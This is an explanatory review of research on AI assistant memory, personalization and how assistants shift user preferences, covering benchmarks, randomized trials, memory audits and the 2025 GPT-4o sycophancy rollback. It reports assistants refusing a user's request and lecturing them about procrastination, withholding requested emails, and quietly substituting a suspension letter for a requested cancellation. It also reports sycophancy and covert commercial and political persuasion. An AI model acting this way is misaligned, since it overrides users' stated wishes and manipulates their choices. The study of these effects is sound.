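A model could do well on irrelevant preferences by ignoring its memory, so a fair test also has to include cases where the preference matters. *PairPref* (2026) tests eight newer models this way, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. It pairs each stored preference with one situation that calls for it and one that doesn't. The main score is how often the model uses the preference in the first situation minus how often it uses it in the second, so a model that always or never uses it scores zero.

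*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a study in which 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. For each question, the same model wrote one answer with access to the person's memories and one without. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9% of the time, and otherwise rated the two about equal. When the instructions encouraged the model to use personal details wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

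The researchers had picked questions for which memory made a large difference, so the study can't show how useful memory is on a typical day. People preferred answers with memory more often than answers without it when the model was GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 5, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro they preferred answers without memory by about two to one.

Automatic judges chose the answers with memory much more often than the users did. Companies often use such judges to test their systems, and sometimes to train them, so a team could add more personal details to every answer, see its scores rise and never notice that users preferred the plainer version.

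### Preferences that have changed

A line in the assistant's memory can also be right when it is stored and wrong six months later. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests for this problem with 360 simulated users, who each have six months of conversations with an assistant. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and comes to prefer direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model has to pick the most suitable of five replies, one of which fits her old preference.

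The test has 4,245 questions, some of them about preferences that didn't change. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right. When they answered wrongly about a changed preference, all 25 models chose the reply that fit the old preference more than a quarter of the time, the share expected if wrong answers were spread evenly. The difference was statistically significant for 23 of them.

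Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, but this overstates how poorly they did. Li and colleagues kept only the questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the history, which removed many questions where the obvious guess is right. Losing track of a long conversation was not the models' only problem, because two of the newest did no better when they saw only the relevant parts. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised those two models' accuracy by 11 to 22 points.

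It isn't obvious how much an assistant should infer about a user's preferences from a new job. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks to choose a realistic rate of preference change for their simulated users. Participants described something new they planned to do, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again two weeks later. The researchers counted an event as changing preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Of the 470 events, 17.5% met this threshold, though some of the changes in ratings may have been noise.

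An assistant that kept the old preferences would therefore have been right after most of these events. The simulated changes are also partly a matter of opinion, because a language model wrote each event together with the new preferences. Many new chief executives might want more Socratic discussion. A sensible assistant could ask, but a model that has to choose among five finished replies can't.

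Other evidence suggests that models miss changes even when people find them obvious. Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), a news item written by an AI model, describes a study of nine models with 27,720 test items. It reports that models were nearly perfect when users stated a change outright, but when an event only implied the change, they got between 2.2% and 13.3% right, compared with 93.3% for people. Presenting the test as an ordinary conversation raised the models' accuracy by 52 points, but they then began to override users' explicitly stated preferences. Because this account is second-hand, it is weak support for the exact figures. If the framing does have this effect, a company could fix one failure and cause the other by rewriting a few lines of instructions.

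Models can also return to an old preference after the user has plainly replaced it. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on dialogues in which users state a new preference and later ask for the current one. The smaller open models often answered with an old preference. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to identify the current preference. When the models made these errors, the probe gave the correct preference an average probability of about 85% in Qwen and 82% in Llama, so the new preference was still available inside the model.

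Repeating the old preference near the question made this worse, even with a note that it was out of date. Moving such a reminder closer to the question raised Qwen's rate of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%, although GPT-4o made no such errors. A memory such as "used to prefer short answers, now likes detail" might therefore make a weak model more likely to give short answers. The strongest models had trouble only with much harder material. In warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the current state in 9 of 40 cases and Opus 4.8 in 18, but both got all 40 right when given a summary of the final state.

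Guo and colleagues also found that multiple-choice questions can hide reliance on old preferences. On another benchmark, 82.1% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors repeated an old preference when it wrote its own answers, compared with 29.4% when it chose from a list, although its overall accuracy was nearly the same. The multiple-choice format of *HorizonBench* may therefore understate how often some models rely on old preferences.

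Assistants misapply preferences and rely on outdated ones partly because each stored line contains so little information. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write memories that also record the evidence for a preference, the situations it covers and whether it still holds. Their system scored highest among the memory systems they compared on two benchmarks. Such a record might show that our user's preference for short answers came from one busy week, but it has no field for whether the assistant's own short answers helped produce the evidence.

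### Users who don't yet know what they want

All these tests assume that the user has a preference for the assistant to find. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, consider someone who wants hiking boots but has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, which affects what ground is safe to walk on. Asking this person what lug depth they prefer won't help. The researchers' model of such users, CoPref, divides product features into three kinds according to what the user needs before they can form a view:

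- Search features, such as price or size, need only a question.
- Experience features need examples, because people recognize what they like when they see it.
- Credence features need an explanation. Few people can say whether they prefer viscose or lyocell until they know how the fabrics differ.

The same feature can belong to different kinds for different people. Saracay and colleagues checked this with 25 participants who imagined buying a sweater. When asked about each of ten features, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. Participants went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

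The study counted any preference a participant wrote down, so it shows that examples and explanations helped people answer, but not whether they would have given the same answers after seeing different sweaters.

In CoShop, the benchmark built on CoPref, an assistant recommends clothes, films or books to a simulated user. In the clothing test, the user starts with a view on about four of the roughly 37 features that matter. The assistant has five turns to talk to the user, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user picks one, and the pair succeeds only if it is the target item that the researchers chose in advance.

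Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when the user had to develop those preferences in conversation. A user choosing at random would have succeeded 20% of the time if the target had always been on the list. When preferences had to develop in conversation, none of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any of the three product areas. Some reports left out or misdescribed features the user needed to choose. In other cases, the assistant hadn't given the examples or explanations that would have helped the user recognize the right item. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine clarifying questions, which works well only if the user already knows the answers.

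The scoring is strict, because a nearly identical sweater counts as a failure. But unlike tests of stored preferences, the benchmark measures whether an assistant can help a person who doesn't know what to say. An assistant can remember everything that person has said about boots and still be of little use.

Saracay and colleagues describe this as preference construction, but under the definitions used here it is preference discovery. Let x* be the hidden target and S_t the set of features on which the user has a view at turn t. For each feature f in S_t, the preferred value is

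φ_f(x*),

the value that the target has for that feature. The conversation can add features to S_t, but it can't change any of the preferred values, and the user never forgets one. Two assistants with very different methods may uncover different features in five turns. Given enough turns and the right explanations, both would lead the user to the same preferences.

In a model of preference construction, the user's preferred value would depend on the conversation so far, h_t, and could be written v_f(h_t). A user who first saw three pairs of heavy boots might then settle on a deeper tread than one who first saw light ones, and there would be no hidden target to score the assistant against. Even an honest explanation could influence such a user. Häubl and Murray found that shoppers gave an attribute more weight when a recommendation tool asked about it, so a long explanation of lug depth might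 make people care about it more than they would after wider reading. CoShop can penalize an assistant for explaining too little, but the assistant's explanations can't shape the user's tastes.

### What simulated users leave out

Simulated users help researchers test how an assistant behaves, because thousands of them can be given the same history with one line changed. They are less useful for learning about people if they imitate people poorly. In the study of ChatGPT memories, a language model that saw the user's question, memories and both answers predicted clear preferences correctly only 59.6% of the time. Part of the gap arises because people are less consistent than a simulated user with fixed tastes. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they favored the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first expressed a clear preference.

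A more basic problem is that the simulated users in *HorizonBench* and CoShop never come to like something because the assistant kept offering it. Their tastes change with life events in *HorizonBench* and stay fixed in CoShop. An assistant could therefore get a perfect score on both and still give Ana and Ben opposite tastes, as the coin toss did. Researchers could build a simulator in which each answer shifts the user's preference, but, as with the formal models, they would need studies of people to know how large to make the shift.

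## Randomized experiments with people who use assistants

Since late 2025, several teams have randomized which assistant people used, what they talked about or what the assistant knew about them, then recorded their stated preferences or their behavior. Using an assistant changes some preferences. Tailoring it to the user has had little additional effect on preferences so far, but most of these trials weren't designed to detect the change that tailoring is most likely to cause.

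### Talking to an AI and choosing one again

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with about 850 people each. They asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather share it with an AI or with another participant, then assigned them a partner at random, regardless of their preference. Each pair exchanged text messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second. The human listener was a stranger with the same instruction as the AI, to be supportive and empathetic.

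Afterwards, people chose a partner for next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The difference appeared whether people had first wanted an AI or a human.

Most of the gap came from the human conversations. By the paper's counts, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group wanted an AI at the start. The share choosing an AI rose by only about two points after people talked with the AI, but fell by about 17 points after they talked with a stranger. One likely reason is that people found the strangers much less judgmental than they had expected. The comparison is rough because the first question was about one particular experience and the second was about a future one.

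Some of this looks like preference discovery. After talking to the AI, people rated its emotional support about a point higher than before, and those who had wanted a human now rated it as highly as the people who preferred AI had at the outset. Someone who learns that an AI is more supportive than expected has changed a belief, but may still want the same things from a conversation. Participants answered immediately after the chat, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts. The researchers excluded about 23% of the human group and 11% of the AI group, mostly because conversations had failed or stalled, but they report that including everyone who had a conversation made little difference.

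The same paper reports a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2% in the personal group and from 24.9% to 34.4% in the free-choice group, but barely changed in the non-personal group (20.2% to 19.0%). In a separate question, the share who would choose a human fell by 10.3 percentage points in the personal group.

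Everyone in the study used ChatGPT, so the overall rise from 25.4% to 31.9% could partly reflect other events that month. The comparison between topics is better evidence, but the personal and non-personal groups already differed by 11 points before the first conversation. If the three groups were about the same size, chance would rarely produce a gap that wide. More than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled dropped out or missed too many tasks, and the people who kept up daily personal conversations with a chatbot may have been those who liked the idea. Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's first answer, which only partly solves this problem. None of their studies varied personalization.

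### What memory and profiles add

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind varied the information a language model received about each person. They had 992 people talk to the model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, always about relationship questions, such as how to set boundaries with somebody. Everyone first completed a long questionnaire about their life and personality. In the control group, the model received no information about the person. In the memory group, it received a summary of the person's earlier sessions, and in the survey group it received a profile based on the questionnaire.

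People noticed the tailoring, and both personalized groups rated the model as much better informed about them. But people's sense of closeness to the model grew by about 0.15 points per session in every group, with no significant difference between groups. Their ratings of its competence and usefulness followed the same pattern. The researchers also tested over-reliance by asking people for unusual uses of a household object and counting how many impossible AI suggestions they accepted. The groups didn't differ on this either.

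Memory added an estimated 0.03 points of closeness per session, with a standard error of 0.03, so the data are compatible with closeness growing more than 50% faster when the model has a memory. As in the ChatGPT study, no group skipped the conversations, so some of the growth over the week may have causes other than the conversations.

The groups did differ on a few outcomes. The memory group disclosed more pieces of personal information as the week went on, although its members didn't report more intimate conversations. They also accepted more of the AI's plausible suggestions in the household-object task. The survey group ended the week more comfortable than the control group about asking human experts for advice. This last result remained significant after correction for multiple tests, though the researchers had changed the planned analysis. The other two results were exploratory and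 uncorrected, and with so many outcomes, a few would reach significance by chance.

On the first day, both personalized groups were less inclined to take the model's advice, by 0.34 points in the memory group and 0.39 in the survey group. The memory group's model had no memories yet, so people in that group were probably not reacting to how much information it had about them. Both personalized models had instructions on how to tailor their answers, which the control model lacked, and the wording of those instructions may have caused both drops.

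A longer trial found similarly little effect of memory. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a model every weekday for four weeks. They randomized whether the model could draw on earlier chats, whether the topics were emotional or political, and how strongly they steered the model toward befriending the user. Access to earlier chats had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model, or on their emotional and social health. It did shift people's view of the model from tool toward friend, by 3 points out of 100. People noticed the difference in memory, rating it 83.6 out of 100 with chat history and 33.0 without.

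### A friendlier assistant

The model's friendliness had clearer effects. Kirk and colleagues controlled it with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity at an adjustable strength. They made five versions, from a cold, formal one to one that joked, claimed to have its own experiences and showed great interest in the user. People found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

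But at the end of the month, users of the friendly versions reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points out of 100 after adjusting for their answers at the start. They also felt sadder when conversations ended. The effects were largest at moderate friendliness, and the most effusive version put some people off. Among another 1,506 people, who talked to a model only once, friendliness a month later had made no detectable difference to their intention to seek AI companionship.

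This is the experiment with people that most resembles the story of Ana and Ben, whose tastes differed only because a coin toss had chosen their defaults. Participants got a friendly or a cold assistant at random, and a month later the two groups wanted somewhat different things from AI. But while Ana and Ben each came to like whatever they were getting, participants grew tired of the friendly assistant and gradually warmed to the cold one. How much people want something evidently doesn't always match how much they enjoy it.

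The groups never swapped assistants, so we can't tell whether people discovered that AI companionship suited them or came to want it because they had it. The result also suggests how tailoring could matter even if knowing facts about the user adds little. A product that sets its tone from a user's first few ratings would tend to pick the friendly version, since those ratings come when that version is most appealing.

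### How opposite changes can cancel out

Using an assistant changes what people want, but personalizing it barely does. Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from differences in what the trials compared.

Suppose a memory feature gives half its users short answers and the other half long ones, and each half comes to prefer the length it receives by half a point. The average preference between short and long answers is then zero, the same as in a control group whose preferences didn't change. A trial that compares the average for users with the feature to the control group's average would find no effect, even though personalization changed every user's preferences.

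Tailoring might push everyone's closeness, over-reliance and trust in the same direction, so it makes sense to compare averages for these outcomes. But neither Akbulut and colleagues nor Kirk and colleagues report whether people's tastes moved towards their own stored profiles, which is the outcome that matters for our user with the line "prefers short answers".

The control groups also got some tailoring, because any modern chatbot adapts to what a user has said earlier in the same conversation. These trials therefore measured only the added effect of earlier sessions or a questionnaire. On the fifth day, the memory group's model had four earlier conversations to draw on. An assistant that someone has used for two years has far more, including its own past guesses, so I don't think five days without a detectable effect offers much reassurance about two years.

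### Hidden hints and open argument

Deliberate persuasion by an assistant should be easier to detect than tailoring. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly split the voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

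The eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The 21-point estimate comes from answers people gave immediately after the conversation, and it would probably have been lower a few weeks later.

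The hints were weak partly because they were rare. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it do so, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. But rarity doesn't fully explain the weak effect. Among people who encountered the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. The hints were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument.

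A chatbot's hidden slant can shift opinions when the topic is certain to come up. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it without saying so. Participants' opinions shifted toward the chatbot's view by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

These findings apply only partly to a user's taste in answers. A chatbot seldom mentions basic income, but every answer has a length and a tone, so an unsuitable default reaches the user every time. But a short answer contains no argument for short answers, so if it changes a user's taste, it presumably does so through habit, which this experiment didn't test.

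Writing assistants are also well timed to influence users, because their suggestions appear while the person is forming a sentence about the topic. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant was biased for or against social media argued for the side it was biased toward twice as often as people who wrote without AI, and more of them said they held that view.

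*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments with 2,582 people, in which biased autocomplete also moved attitudes in a survey after the task. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift. Reading ready-made arguments shifted attitudes less than writing with the assistant did. That fits the experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, in which people who gave reasons for a view that wasn't theirs moved further towards it.

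The assistant may influence people partly by changing what comes to mind. *Reactive Writers* (2026) analyzed 1,290 writing sessions and found that people with an assistant covered a narrower range of topics than people without one, and that the topics differed depending on whether the assistant was positive or critical. For example, someone who reads five suggestions about loneliness may never think of the old friends they found online.

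In an experiment with 2,004 people, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that AI summaries above the search results shifted attitudes more than summaries halfway down the page. Position made no such difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

### Shopping with an assistant that has favourites

Shopping experiments can measure what people choose as well as what they say. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular readers of e-books pick a book to keep. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so someone choosing without steering should pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

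| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly spotted the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

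The last column shows how accurately, on average, people identified the sponsored books, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero. The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance.

Salvi and colleagues then offered people a dollar in place of their book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, so people valued a book the chatbot had promoted about as much as one they had found by searching. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot, which means roughly one in seven of those who had first kept the book gave it up.

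This might mean that the chatbot had created a real liking for the book, but around two thirds of people preferred a dollar to whichever book they had chosen, so most of them can't have cared much. In a large catalogue, a reader might also like dozens of titles equally, and steering them from one to another would change their choice without changing their taste. The experiment shows how easily a persuasive assistant can determine choices people don't feel strongly about. Much of what an assistant does for people, from picking a restaurant to wording an email, involves choices of this kind.

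### An assistant that sticks to the old plan

A personalized assistant can also affect what people do by acting on what they used to want. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied this form of lock-in in three ways, starting with 118 public reports from users. One user had asked for another image prompt, calling it a final attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, told the user this was procrastination and refused to help. Such reports show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often. In another case, a programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for some anyway, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. The refusal served this user because they had stated a meta-preference in advance.

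Yang then tested six models. Each talked for ten rounds with a simulated executive about the executive's decision to remove an employee called Alex. The executive then made a request that contradicted the conversation, such as asking for a letter offering Alex the job back after agreeing that Alex should stay away. The models produced the requested text in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 complied in all of its runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in only 4 of 45. Without the earlier conversation, the five models that Yang could still test complied all 130 times. Of the 197 texts, 71 contained unrequested changes, mostly added apologies.

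In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation not to take a company public and asked for an email telling the board. Of 90 responses, only 9 carried out that decision, 45 withheld the email, and 36 announced a pause or delay instead. The executive never explained the change of mind about Alex, so a good human assistant might also have checked before sending anything, but would have done so by asking rather than by quietly writing a different email.

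The third study tested how such a substitution affects people. Yang had 360 Americans imagine investing $10,000 in a start-up. They used an AI assistant, whose replies Yang had scripted, to write and send a letter recommending the investment to others. Later in the story, a major investor pulled out. All the participants chose to withdraw completely and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang randomly assigned how the assistant responded. Participants couldn't edit the letter, but they could send it, ask for changes or hold it back.

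| Assistant's response | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a suspension letter | Finally said they wanted suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 0% | 43.3% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the person's own main reason for investing | 46.8% | 0% | 64.5% |
| Questioned it without citing anything from the past | 55.0% | 0% | 56.7% |
| Asked whether the person wanted its opinion first | 60.7% | 0% | 57.4% |
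| Openly resisted, citing their shared history | 59.6% | 0% | 59.6% |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment | 11.7% | 75.0% | 70.0% |

In the last group, 45 of 60 people sent the suspension letter, although its full text was on the screen. Their ratings of how inclined the assistant was to question their decision were no higher than those from people whose assistant had simply obeyed. When asked afterwards what they wanted, 34 of the 45 said suspension and 11 still said cancellation.

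The assistant didn't necessarily trick those 11 people into acting against their wishes, because the obedient assistant's group shows a similar mismatch. In that group, 26 people ended up saying they wanted suspension but only seven had sent nothing, so at least 19 must have sent a cancellation letter and then said they preferred to suspend. Perhaps many weren't attached to either option, which would be understandable with imaginary money, or changed their minds after sending the letter. The difference in what people sent is stronger evidence, because the share who carried out their original instruction fell from 88.3% to 11.7%.

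The substitution may also have changed what people wanted, since 70.0% of that group favoured suspension at the end, compared with 43.3% of the group with the obedient assistant. But Yang asked for their views only after they had sent the letter, so some may have missed the switch and then adopted the letter's position as their own, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments defended faces they hadn't picked. Others may have noticed the switch and agreed with it, and the study can't distinguish between the two groups.

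The second and third rows also compare a personalized challenge with an impersonal one. Citing the person's own reasons made no detectable difference to whether they sent the letter, but with about 60 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

### Fine-tuning for one user

Unlike the trials described so far, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model on individuals' data. It involved 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers in 2023. The researchers used those ratings to train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. One learned from everyone's pooled ratings. The other also learned a short string of numbers for each person, which the software added to the model's input whenever that person used it.

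Two years later, the same people talked to both versions without knowing which was which. They also tried the original model and one given a written description of them. On a 100-point scale, they rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the original and the individual version 5.8 points above it. Tailoring to the individual therefore added about 1.5 points over training on everybody. The model with the written description scored below the original, largely because its answers were shorter.

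Both fine-tuned versions were half a point more sycophantic on a ten-point scale than the models without fine-tuning, and people rated more sycophantic conversations higher. The pooled version was trained on the same kind of ratings, so tailoring to individuals may not be the cause of the increase.

Which model people appeared to prefer also depended on how the researchers measured preference. The model people rated highest was also the one they said they would pay the most for 72% of the time. Stated preferences matched behaviour, such as which model people wrote to first, only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% expected from random choice among four models. As at the casino, the results violated Slovic's principle that equivalent methods should give the same ranking.

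*PRISM-X* measured which of four models people liked during a session of about an hour. Each person tried all four, so the study couldn't compare people who had used the individual version for a long time with people who hadn't. In one sign of stability, 92% of participants agreed that a description they had written in 2023 of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences, even though the share who used chatbots daily had risen from 5% to 32% over the two years. However, the researchers showed them the old text before asking, and the Lund experiments found that people readily endorse views presented to them as their own.

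Akbulut and colleagues cite a large, related persuasion experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, who personalized political arguments through prompts, fine-tuning and reward models. They found that personalization made the arguments only slightly more persuasive compared with changes such as a larger model or different training. But they tested whether personalized arguments changed political opinions, and didn't give people their own fine-tuned assistant to get used to.

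None of these trials randomly assigned people to a model fine-tuned on their own choices or one fine-tuned on pooled choices, had them use it for weeks, and then measured what each group wanted. Kirk and colleagues already had both kinds of model and 530 participants, so their study mainly lacked a longer period of use.

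## What records of deployed assistants show

The trials with people lasted about three months at most. Many people have used ChatGPT or Claude for years, and records of that use show what assistants do when no researcher is running the conversation. These records can show what a system stored and what users approved of, but they have no comparison group because nobody randomly assigned users to an assistant or a memory setting.

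### What ChatGPT writes down about people

European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and researchers have used this right to study ChatGPT. The dataset used in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) came from 300 users, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They requested their files from OpenAI and donated them to the researchers. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the files of 80 of these users, mostly from Europe and the United States, for every memory ChatGPT had saved. They found 2,050 memories, belonging to 65 users, and matched each one with the user's message just before it.

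Only 84 of those messages, or 4%, contained an instruction such as "remember", "save" or "note that". Dash and colleagues count the other 96% of entries as ones the system created on its own. A keyword search can miss requests that use different words, but Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got almost the same figure, 95%, from 7,051 entries. Their 766 donors lived in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and their search covered four languages and allowed for typing errors. Neither figure measures whether users objected. In one example, ChatGPT saved a memory after a user wrote "I prefer work life balance", and that user might be glad it did.

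In conversations where the system saved anything, it did so after only about 9% of the user's messages. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the saved entries by the mental states they described, such as emotions, beliefs or intentions, and checked a sample by hand. About 52% of all entries described a mental state. Of those, 73% recorded a desire, a category that includes preferences and goals. Roughly 780 entries, or 38% of the total, were therefore about what the user wanted or liked.

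### How a faithful record can mislead

Dash and colleagues conclude that the memories are mostly faithful, with 84% directly grounded in the user's context. That figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the text the researchers compared it with, and it depends heavily on which text they used.

| Text compared with the memory | Share of the memory's words found there |
|---|---|
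| The user's message just before it | 47% |
| That message and the user's earlier ones in the conversation | 63% |
| The same, plus earlier memories from that conversation | 70% |
| The same, plus memories from past conversations | 84% |

The last two rows include notes that ChatGPT itself had written. Some of the increase may be trivial, because many memories contain the word "user". But Dash and colleagues suggest that earlier memories may influence later ones, so part of the 84% may come from the system repeating its own notes. GPT-4o also checked each memory against the fullest version of the record, and classified 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported.

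Word overlap can't detect what a memory leaves out. Suppose a user writes "short answers only today, please" and the system stores "short answers only". Every word of the memory appears in the message, so it scores 100%, even though it omits "today", which limited the request to one day. In a real case, a donor wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". That is probably true, but the donor could have been making a playlist for somebody else.

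Zaman and Hoque found the same loss of context with illness. People who described a symptom got entries such as "User experiences a persistent dry cough", which would still be in memory after they recovered. The researchers argue that ChatGPT selectively turns passing symptoms into permanent traits, but their counts don't support the word "selectively". Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations and only 4% of those in memories. ChatGPT seems to have left out most symptoms and stored a few without an end date.

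Dash and colleagues found far more desires and intentions than emotions and perceptions among the psychological entries, and concluded that ChatGPT favours lasting information. But they treated desires as lasting by definition and didn't follow anyone to see whether the desires lasted. Many probably did, since most events in Li and colleagues' panel left people's preferences largely unchanged.

Suppose 20 of a user's 100 stored preferences were temporary and are no longer true a year later. An auditor who checks every entry against its original chat will still find that all 100 match, so somebody has to ask the user again to find the 20 that are out of date.

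OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that saved memories "tend to go stale over time". Both audits cover the older system, which used those saved memories. The new system draws on many chats at once, so researchers may no longer be able to trace an entry to a single message.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Unlike a memory, which affects one person's answers, ratings from many people can change the model they all share. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this went wrong. OpenAI trains its models with reward signals, scores that make highly rated responses more likely. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, with several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

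The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably added to the problem, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's checks before release had mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which gives two versions to separate groups of users, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

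Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good, and to giving more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

Williams and colleagues had produced much the same failure with simulated users a few months earlier. The cause is less clear in the real case, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures. The case also doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed, since users who rated agreement highly may have liked it all along. It does show a weakness of A/B tests, which record how people react at the time. A version that people enjoy at first but later regret can therefore win.

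OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory generally does so. In its first post on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company observed that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, which is a reasonable argument for personalization. But a personal model trained on the same kind of ratings could become sycophantic in the same way, and testers would find this harder to notice because every user would have a different version.

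### Users who ask Claude for a verdict

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for deeper influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, calls a value judgement distorted if it isn't true to the person's own values. Since a chat rarely reveals those values, the researchers counted conversations with the potential for distortion, which arises when a user hands moral judgements over to the assistant.

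To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded them on four levels from none to severe. In a mild case, the user occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion on a question of values. In a moderate case, the user asks regularly, with requests such as "tell me if I'm a good person". In a severe case, the user systematically relies on the assistant's moral judgement.

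Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. In the sample, 7,883 conversations, about half a percent, were moderate or severe. Many concerned a partner, relative or colleague. Users asked who was right, and Claude often gave a firm verdict, such as that a partner was "toxic" or that the user should leave. Nearly all of these users had asked for a judgement, and few pushed back.

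The study also graded two related problems, the potential for false beliefs and users handing over personal decisions. Together, moderate or severe cases of the three made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

When cases are this rare, small grading errors matter. More than 95% of Opus's grades were within one level of a human's, but that includes grades of "severe" where a person would have said "moderate". If Opus wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%.

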